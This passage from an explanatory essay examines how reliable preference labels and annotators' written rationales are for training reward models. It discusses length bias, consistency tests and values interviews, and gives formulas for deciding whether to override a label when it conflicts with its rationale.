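| Non-attitude | No real opinion | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever came to mind | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a failure to read the response | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is not yet firm | 1 |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

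These figures don't tell us how common genuine preferences are, because the researchers classified only ratings they had already found to be inconsistent. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since PRISM participants often saw several models' answers side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a higher score next to worse answers.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words, and found that the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

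The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who removed the inconsistent annotators might be removing people who see less harm rather than people without opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

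### Applying the same tests to reasons

Researchers could look for the same four marks in stated reasons. To test stability, they could show an annotator the same pair of responses a month later and ask her to explain her choice again. To test for effects of presentation, they could swap the two responses. If she praises the accuracy of whichever response is on the right, her reason probably depends on her choice.

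Differences between an annotator's answers are harder to interpret when the wording of the question changes, because one wording may ask for a cause and another for a justification. An annotator who answers "What made you choose this?" with "I was tired" and "What is better about this one?" with "it's clearer" has not contradicted herself.

The prediction test is the most useful, and researchers could run it with the single-feature pairs that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. A reason that did not cause a choice can still pass, because the test is whether it predicts the annotator's other choices. The test also fits the weaker causal premise that a value must motivate a person at some time.

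The other three tests are easier to pass without holding the value. An annotator who writes "more accurate" every time because her employer likes it will give reasons that are stable, coherent, and unaffected by the order of the responses. Another annotator might fail the stability test because she has learned more about medical advice and decided that warnings matter more than brevity. Her new reason may express her values better than the old one.

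Reasons could also reveal differences in interpretation that consistency tests on labels cannot detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. A sentence of explanation might show which meaning an annotator used, even if it misreports what caused the choice.

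Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest that asking people about their preferences partly forms them. On the constitutive view, the same could happen with reasons, and an annotator's reason might pass the tests partly because the researcher kept testing it.

### Asking about values in an interview

An annotator who writes "more accurate" reveals little about what she means by accuracy, or when she would give it up. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to learn more by having a chatbot interview people. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. For example, when you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you may value being able to talk intimately there.

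They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about a possible abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in replying. The interviewer, built on the language model GPT-4, then asked what the participant pays attention to when making such choices.

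If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer could ask what good the rule protects. It could also ask for a story about a time the participant had lived by the value or, if they had none, about someone they admired for living by it. GPT-4 then wrote a *values card*, with a title and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. A value someone calls "honesty" might become a card about admitting the limits of the evidence or one about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

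Next, participants read GPT-4's stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. The researchers combined these votes into a *moral graph*, which records the values people consider wiser in a given situation. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links between them. To train a model, a developer could look up the highest-ranked value for a situation and have annotators or a language model rate responses by how well they follow it. Klingefjord and colleagues left that training for later work.

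The interview draws on more than one account of giving a reason. The questions about past choices fit the causal view, since they are meant to find a value that has already guided the person. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that asking about past choices makes values harder to fake, because people learn what to attend to by living by a value. But a participant who has no story of their own can describe someone they admire, and may never have acted on the value themselves. That description is evidence of the participant's own values only on the endorsement view. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, so the interview may have helped to form some of the values it recorded, as we would expect on the constitutive view.

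97 percent of participants arrived at a card, and 89 percent felt that the process represented them well. These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 wrote the cards in warm, agreeable language. When participants chose which values were wise for their question, they picked cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards are so appealing that people will accept almost any of them. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a card from a stranger's interview and seeing whether they recognise it as their own.

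Researchers could also check whether people act on their cards, for instance by having them choose between responses a few weeks later. The interview asks people to recall what they attended to, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect some of those memories to be guesses.

All three researchers and many others have since developed the idea into a broader research programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and that a constitution in ordinary language does not specify what counts as a value. It proposes "thick models of value", which would represent why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. The paper acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

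*AI and My Values* (2026) checked the machine's account more directly. People chatted with an AI system, which then described their values based on the conversations. In 90-minute interviews, they went through what it had got right and what it had missed. Where they disagreed with it, the researchers asked participants whether the AI was wrong or had noticed something they had not seen in themselves. A participant's answer shows which description she endorses, but to find out whether she had a blind spot, the researchers would also need to look at her choices outside the conversation.

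## When the choice and the reason point to different answers

A user asks a chatbot how long the Hundred Years' War lasted. One response is a single line that gives the length as 116 years, from 1337 to 1453. The other has four paragraphs on archers, sieges and Joan of Arc, and gives the length as exactly a hundred years. An annotator picks the longer response and writes, "It is more accurate."

If the developer trains on her label, the reward model will learn to score the long response higher. If the developer goes by her reason instead, the short response should score higher, because it has the right dates.

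Cases like this are probably common. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of true claims in a model's response falls as the response gets longer, possibly because the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then adds less reliable details. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred responses to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with lower safety scores.

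In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such labels in a public Anthropic dataset. They estimated how much each label worsened a reward model's predictions on comparisons in which the better response was also concise. People then checked the 100 labels with the worst effect and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random.

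### A mistake about accuracy or an idle reason

The annotator may have believed that the war lasted a hundred years, as its name suggests, and chosen the response that agreed with her. In that case her reason did cause her choice, and she was wrong only about the dates. The developer can give her the correct dates and relabel the pair if she switches. This correction is consistent with all three views, because it takes the same concern that led to her choice and applies it to the right facts.

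She may instead have liked the long response for its length and never compared the dates. In that case, her stated reason played no part in her choice, and correcting her about the history doesn't address what did. The developer needs to find out whether she wants length to count for so much.

The two problems can also occur together. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to see longer answers as more factual. If length made the long response seem accurate to her, giving her the dates would fix this label, but she would probably make the same mistake on the next unfamiliar subject, so links to sources would help her more.

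If she switches after learning the correct dates, accuracy may still have played no part in her first choice. She might have chosen by length and switched because she now knows that one response is wrong. A better test of whether her reason affected that choice is to give both responses the same correct dates. If she still picks the longer one, then to choose it she didn't need to believe it was more accurate.

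A record of what she read can also help. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred 1,000 pairs of responses, so that annotators had to uncover the words with the mouse as they read. After each choice, the annotators ticked a reason such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". They often skipped the ends of responses, especially of the ones they rejected. They reread the response they chose in 38 percent of trials and the one they rejected in 25 percent.

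If our annotator never uncovered the dates in the short response, she can't have compared them with those in the long one, and "more accurate" was at best a guess. If she did read both, the record still doesn't show that the comparison made any difference to her.

### What to do with the label on each view

On the causal view, the developer should keep the label as a record of what moved the labeler, and test her reason by varying accuracy and length separately. The labeler might compare two long responses, one with the right dates and one with the wrong dates, and then a long and a short response with the same dates. If she picks either response equally often in the first comparison and picks the longer one in the second, her choices depend on length and not accuracy. The developer would need many such comparisons, on subjects the labeler knows something about, to be confident.

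Yang, Chen and colleagues (*JudgmentBench*, 2026) ran part of this test with practising lawyers. A language model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better documents were nearly always longer. The researchers later took pairs that 12 of the lawyers had judged, rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one, and asked the same lawyers to choose again. Across 300 pairs, the lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

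Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This makes L about 13 percentage points and Q about 7, so roughly two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. The lawyers may have been right to favour longer documents, which may contain more useful analysis. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length. In our example, a developer can separate L from Q more cleanly by adding true paragraphs about the war without changing the dates.

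Even a clear result would only show what influences the annotator's choices. The developer would still have to decide whether a chatbot should give people more of it.

On the endorsement view, the developer should show her the conflict. A neutral note might read: "You chose the second response and wrote that it was more accurate. The war lasted from 1337 to 1453. Which response would you choose now?" If she keeps her reason and switches to the short response, the developer relabels the pair. She might instead keep her choice and give up her reason, because she thinks someone who asks about the war probably wants to hear about it and can look up the dates. The developer then keeps the label and discards the rationale. She might also want a response with both the story and the right dates, and then neither label describes her view well.

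Some people change their answer for no particular reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They did so 74 percent of the time where they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

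If 40 percent of annotators changed their choice after seeing a conflict, most of them might have changed it anyway. To find out, the developer needs a comparison group that chooses again without seeing the conflict. Even a real effect may not last, because the confrontation experiments with lotteries suggest that some people side with whichever argument they read last.

On the constitutive view, it may be too early to tell. The developer would watch the annotator's next few dozen comparisons to see whether she begins to choose by accuracy rather than length.

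But annotators also change with practice. The annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) worked faster when they repeated a task, and their new labels matched their old ones only moderately. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months, and the researchers thought the ratings changed mainly because the annotator had become better at spotting errors. Our annotator might likewise have grown stricter about accuracy without ever writing a reason. The developer could test this by giving the same pairs to annotators who choose without writing reasons, and checking whether they become just as strict.

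### When nobody can ask her again

Often the annotator has left, and the developer has only her label and her rationale. Her endorsed answer is the response she would choose after informed reflection. Suppose labels match the endorsed answer at rate *a*, the answers implied by rationales match it at rate *b*, and their errors are independent. In our example, the rationale implies the short response once somebody has checked the dates, so *b* also depends on how well the developer checks facts.

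With only two responses to choose from, exactly one of the label and the rationale is right whenever they disagree. The rationale alone is right with probability b(1 − a), and the label alone is right with probability a(1 − b). Therefore:

P(rationale right | they disagree) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

For 1,000 annotations with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.8, the expected numbers are:

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong |
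|---|---|---|
| Label right | 560 | 140 |
| Label wrong | 240 | 60 |

The label and the rationale disagree in 380 cases, and the rationale is right in 240 of them, or 63 percent. If *b* is only 0.6, the rationale is right in 180 of 460 disagreements, or 39 percent. A developer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore override the label only if *b* is greater than *a*.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because many people write a rationale to defend the choice they have just made. Suppose half of all rationales are written only for that purpose. These always imply the same answer as the label, so they are right 70 percent of the time. If the other half are still right 80 percent of the time, with errors independent of the label's, all rationales together are right 75 percent of the time. Putting 0.75 into the formula gives 56 percent. But every disagreement comes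 from the second half, so when the rationale and the label disagree, the rationale is still right 63 percent of the time.

In this example, the mistake does not change which answer is more likely to be right, but it could change what the developer does. A developer who overrides labels only when at least 60 percent sure would keep these labels, and would be wrong more often than right.

A different version of the formula avoids the problem. Let *D* be the share of all annotations in which the label and the rationale disagree. Cases in which both are right add equally to *a* and *b*. So b − a is the share in which only the rationale is right minus the share in which only the label is right, and *D* is the sum of those two shares. It follows that:

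P(rationale right | they disagree) = 1/2 + (b − a) / (2D)

This holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as *a* and *b* are the overall rates. A developer can count *D* without knowing any endorsed answers. When half the rationales defend the label, *D* falls from 38 to 19 percent and *b* − *a* falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the result stays at 63 percent.

The developer can also train the reward model on the pair as 63 percent for the short response and 37 percent for the long one, instead of reversing the label outright. The penalty is then lowest when the short response scores about 0.54 points higher, whereas a reversed label would keep pushing the two scores apart.

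### What counts as the right answer

For any of this to work, the developer must know *a* and *b*, and both depend on what the developer treats as the endorsed answer. If professional fact-checkers supply that answer, rationales that mention accuracy will do very well, because fact-checkers look for accuracy. If the developer uses people's later choices and gives them no new information, any lasting bias towards length will make the labels look better than they are. If people see their old rationale before they choose again, some will stick to it to be consistent.

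In the study by Min and colleagues, the people who found 47 wrong labels had not made those labels themselves. Their judgments are good evidence that something was wrong with the labels, but weaker evidence of what the original annotators would have endorsed.

The best available standard is probably a new set of answers from a sample of the same annotators, who see the relevant facts but not their old labels or rationales. These answers will contain errors too. If they match the endorsed answers 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of those in the labels and rationales, true rates of 0.7 and 0.8 will appear as 0.66 and 0.74, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.08.

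The developer should also estimate the rates separately for different kinds of question, because an annotator's reasons may be a better guide than her choices when she compares medical answers but a worse one when she compares poems.

### When overriding the choice does harm

Some rationales imply no answer, such as the vague praise that Wu's annotators often wrote. A language model asked which response such a remark supports will usually give an answer anyway, since Wojtowicz and colleagues found that language models reliably produce reasonable explanations for a choice they are shown. If the model's answer is no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5. With *a* at 0.7, overriding the label would be wrong in 70 percent of disagreements, so the developer should leave these rationales out.

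A rationale can also be clear because the annotator knows what the developer wants to read. If the instructions stress accuracy and everyone writes "more accurate", then overriding the labels to match the rationales means choosing whichever response passes a fact-check. That may be a good way to train a chatbot on history, but the developer could have done it without annotators and should not describe the result as what the annotators value. A respectable reason may also hide a prejudice, and then enforcing the reason more consistently would not make the data fairer.

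People can be better at choosing than at explaining. An experienced editor may see that a paragraph is wrong for its readers but give only "flows better" as the reason for changing it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through their choices than through written instructions. The paper's analyses suggest that they had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Many also failed to recognise which method worked better for them.

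The lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues seem at first to be another example. They picked the document of higher intended quality 67 percent of the time when choosing between two, but when they scored documents against a list of criteria, the higher-quality one came out ahead only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring a document took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a choice.

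This could be evidence of skill that the criteria didn't capture. But anyone who had always picked the longer document would have been right 99 percent of the time, and the lawyers' preference for the better documents disappeared when the weaker ones were longer. Other experts wrote the criteria, so the study doesn't show how well the lawyers could have explained their own choices. Where such skill exists, *a* will be higher than *b*, and the formula will favour the label. A developer could go wrong by estimating *b* on questions of fact and then applying it to questions of judgement, where a person's choices may be wiser than their principles, as Huckleberry Finn's were.

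Developers can also read their own preferences into what annotators write. If an annotator writes "clear and thorough", a developer who thinks chatbots talk too much may notice "clear" and count the remark in favour of the short response, while another may notice "thorough" and count it in favour of the long one.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, written instructions and past choices led to different answers in 25 percent of cases for Claude and 28 percent for GPT. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT 49 percent. So the model used to interpret the data can determine whether the words or the choices are followed. One safeguard is to have two people read each rationale without seeing the label, and to let them answer "neither". If they disagree, the developer should not override anything.

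### Asking again, waiting, or keeping both

If the annotator is still available, asking her right away takes little effort. She has just read the responses and can explain what she meant. But she is still as tired as when she wrote her reason, and she may want to defend it.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 89 percent of their own.

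One of these items was a text about newspaper preprints, which might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" each. An annotator first labeled this as contradicting a claim that preprints can cost as much as $5, but rejected that label on review, presumably because the text gives only a minimum price. Two of the three colleagues still accepted the label, so asking colleagues would have been a poor substitute for asking the annotator.

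The 89 percent can't be compared directly with the 68 percent for people who chose between responses again after three days, because the tasks differ. Agreeing that an explanation makes sense is easier than making the same choice again from scratch, and questions about what follows from a sentence have clearer answers than questions about which response is better.

Waiting and then asking again also takes a lot of annotators' time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, although reviewing only their own work would have taken less. Some annotators will have left by then, and those who remain may have learnt things that give them good reasons to change their answers.

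A developer can save money by asking only about conflicts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which uses people's reasons to train robots in simulation, similarly suggests requesting reasons only where they are likely to help most. In the example where half the rationales defend the label, 190 of 1,000 annotations contain a conflict. Asking about those 190 would take a little over six hours at two minutes each, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000.

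But in that example the label and the rationale are both wrong in another 180 cases, and the developer would never ask about them because the two agree. Asking again about a random sample of the agreements is therefore worthwhile too. Ghafouri and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that such checks are too burdensome, arguing that even a small set of repeated items provides some information about the rest.

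The developer could also keep the label and the rationale as separate pieces of evidence. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in weak moments. A system that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices could both be confident about what she wants, but at least one would be wrong.

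The standard way to combine two independent sources is to multiply the probabilities they give, but this can produce a poor answer when one source rests on a false assumption. Suppose that, based on our annotator's label, a system assigns an 89 percent probability that she mainly wants length, 10 percent that she wants a friendly tone, and 1 percent that she wants accuracy. Based on her rationale, it assigns 1 percent to length, 10 percent to tone, and 89 percent to accuracy. If the three were equally likely to begin with, multiplying makes tone the most likely answer (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0100, against 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0089 for each of the others), even though each source gave it only a 10 percent probability.

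Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend staying uncertain over a range of possibilities, avoiding actions that would be hard to undo, and asking when the answer matters. In another example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. She could pay $9 for a one-hour flight, $1 for a nine-hour flight, or a price in between for a two-hour or five-hour flight. The assistant should keep all of these options open and check with her before booking.

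This caution leaves a system unsure what people want, so it will ask more questions and do less for them. Caution also doesn't help when the choice and the reason are wrong in the same way, as when a rationale merely defends a bad label. And a developer who trains a single reward model must eventually combine the two records into one score. Storing them separately lets the developer change how they are combined when better evidence arrives, because overwriting the label would erase the record of what the annotator chose.

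Keeping both the label and the rationale may also help the developer find an answer that the original pair did not offer. The annotator's label suggests she enjoyed reading about the war, and her rationale suggests she wants the facts to be right. The developer could have a model correct the dates in the long response and see whether she, or someone like her, prefers the new version to both originals.
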